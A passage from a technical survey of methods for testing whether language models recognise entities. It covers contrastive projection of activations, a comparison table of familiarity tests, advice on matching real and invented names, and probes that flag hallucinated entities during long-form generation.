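A familiarity score does not reveal which facts the model associates with a name. Tuomi (2026), in *Contrastive Projection*, compares two matched prompts instead and converts the difference between their activations into scores for vocabulary tokens:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s} = W_U(\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_2)$$

The model uses the matrix $W_U$ after its last layer to turn an activation into token scores. The highest scores in $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ belong to tokens associated with the first prompt, and the lowest to tokens associated with the second. Subtracting cancels what the prompts share, such as common words that would fit after either.

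Tuomi compared Nikola Tesla with a fictional inventor, Ludvig von Vogelkirche, in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters. Both prompts gave a birth year and ended with "invented the", and the model completed both confidently. The difference between the two prompts showed tokens such as "alternating" and "electric" for Tesla, but only pieces of the name, such as "Vog" and "von", for Vogelkirche. Because the two names differ in length by seven tokens, Tuomi repeated the test with "Halvard Kessler", a fictional name as long as those used for Tesla, Marie Curie and Newton. The real names again showed related facts, such as "gravity" for Newton, while the fictional name showed pieces of itself and unrelated tokens.

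Another example shows why uncertainty about the next token can be misleading. Phi-2 gave the height of Mount Cook in New Zealand as 3,724 metres, which is correct, and the height of the invented Mount Silverhorn as about 2,800 metres. Its predictions had similar entropies, 2.14 and 2.36. The differences between the activations distinguished the two mountains more clearly, with "volcano" and "climbers" for Mount Cook and only round numbers for Mount Silverhorn.

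Tuomi picked these cases by hand from several hundred readings and reports no detection rate. The real entities are all famous, so it is unclear what the method would show for a person the model has learned only one or two facts about. A missing token is weak evidence of missing knowledge, because a token must exceed a certain strength to appear among the top results. The tokens also vary between networks. For four other contrasts, such as hot against cold, five Pythia models that differed only in their random starting parameters shared an average of 8% of their top tokens, although all five distinguished the two sides.

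### Choosing between the tests

The choice depends on whether the researcher has access to the activations, and on whether the question is about recognition or about correct answers.

| Test | What it needs | What it gives | Checked against | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Answers | Acceptance or refusal | Invented names | Wording, refusal policy |
| Semantic entropy | Several answers and a model to group them | Disagreement in meaning | Fabricated and obscure names, correct answers | Stable guesses, repeated refusals |
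| Name probability | Output probabilities | Average log-probability | Page views | Common-looking names, tokenisation |
| KEEN | Activations, entities with marked answers | Expected share of correct answers | Accuracy on new entities, biographies | Type of entity, easy questions |
| Familiarity probe | Activations, labelled names | Familiarity score | Fabricated and obscure names, page views | Spelling, length, template |
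| Activation concentration | Activations, labelled names to choose a layer | Familiarity score | Fabricated and obscure names, page views | Spelling, choice of layer |
| Contrastive projection | Activations, a matched prompt | Tokens associated with each name | Hand-picked pairs | Poorly matched prompts, choice of examples |

The best way to avoid odd-looking invented names is to use real names that the model is unlikely to have learned about. These should match the known names in length and type, and every prompt should use the same template. A baseline given only the spelling of each name then shows how much of a probe's score could come from the remaining differences. The training set also needs obscure real names, because a probe trained only on famous and invented names can still learn to detect whether a name is invented.

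A test that reads only the activation at the end of a name can't distinguish an unknown person from a famous one with the same name if the preceding text is also the same. For example, the model computes exactly the same activation for an unknown accountant called Robert Lewandowski as for the footballer. A description before the name, such as "the accountant", gives the model information it could use to distinguish them, but the tests above don't address whether it does.

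A name that partly matches a well-known person's can also cause false recognition, as with the GPT-2 neuron that responded to famous surnames with the wrong first names. To test for this, a researcher could swap the first names of well-known people, so that "Robert Lewandowski" and "Adam Małysz", a ski jumper, become "Adam Lewandowski" and "Robert Małysz". Both groups would then contain the same first names and surnames equally often, and only the combinations would differ. The researcher would still have to search for and remove combinations that belong to real people the model may have learned about.

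Even a test that passes all these checks covers only the entity, not individual facts about it. Gottesman and Geva point out that KEEN might predict that 55% of what a model writes about Napoleon will be true without indicating whether the model knows which military academy he attended. A researcher has to test that fact separately, for example by checking whether the model ranks the right academy above plausible wrong ones.

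### Invented entities in long answers

In the methods so far, the researcher supplies the name, but in a long answer the model may introduce names itself, such as that of a court case that never happened. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extended entity-recognition probes to long answers to try to flag such names while the model is still writing.

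Detecting invented entities in text a model generates differs from testing a list of names, because the detector has to find the names in running text and the activation at each one also reflects everything the model has already written. The model is likely to have assigned a high probability to a name it generated, so a probability score is less useful as a warning than it would be for a name supplied by a user. The criterion for success also differs, since a name counts as invented if it matches nothing in the world, whatever the model learned. A detector could meet this criterion and still miss false claims about real entities, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, where both names are real.
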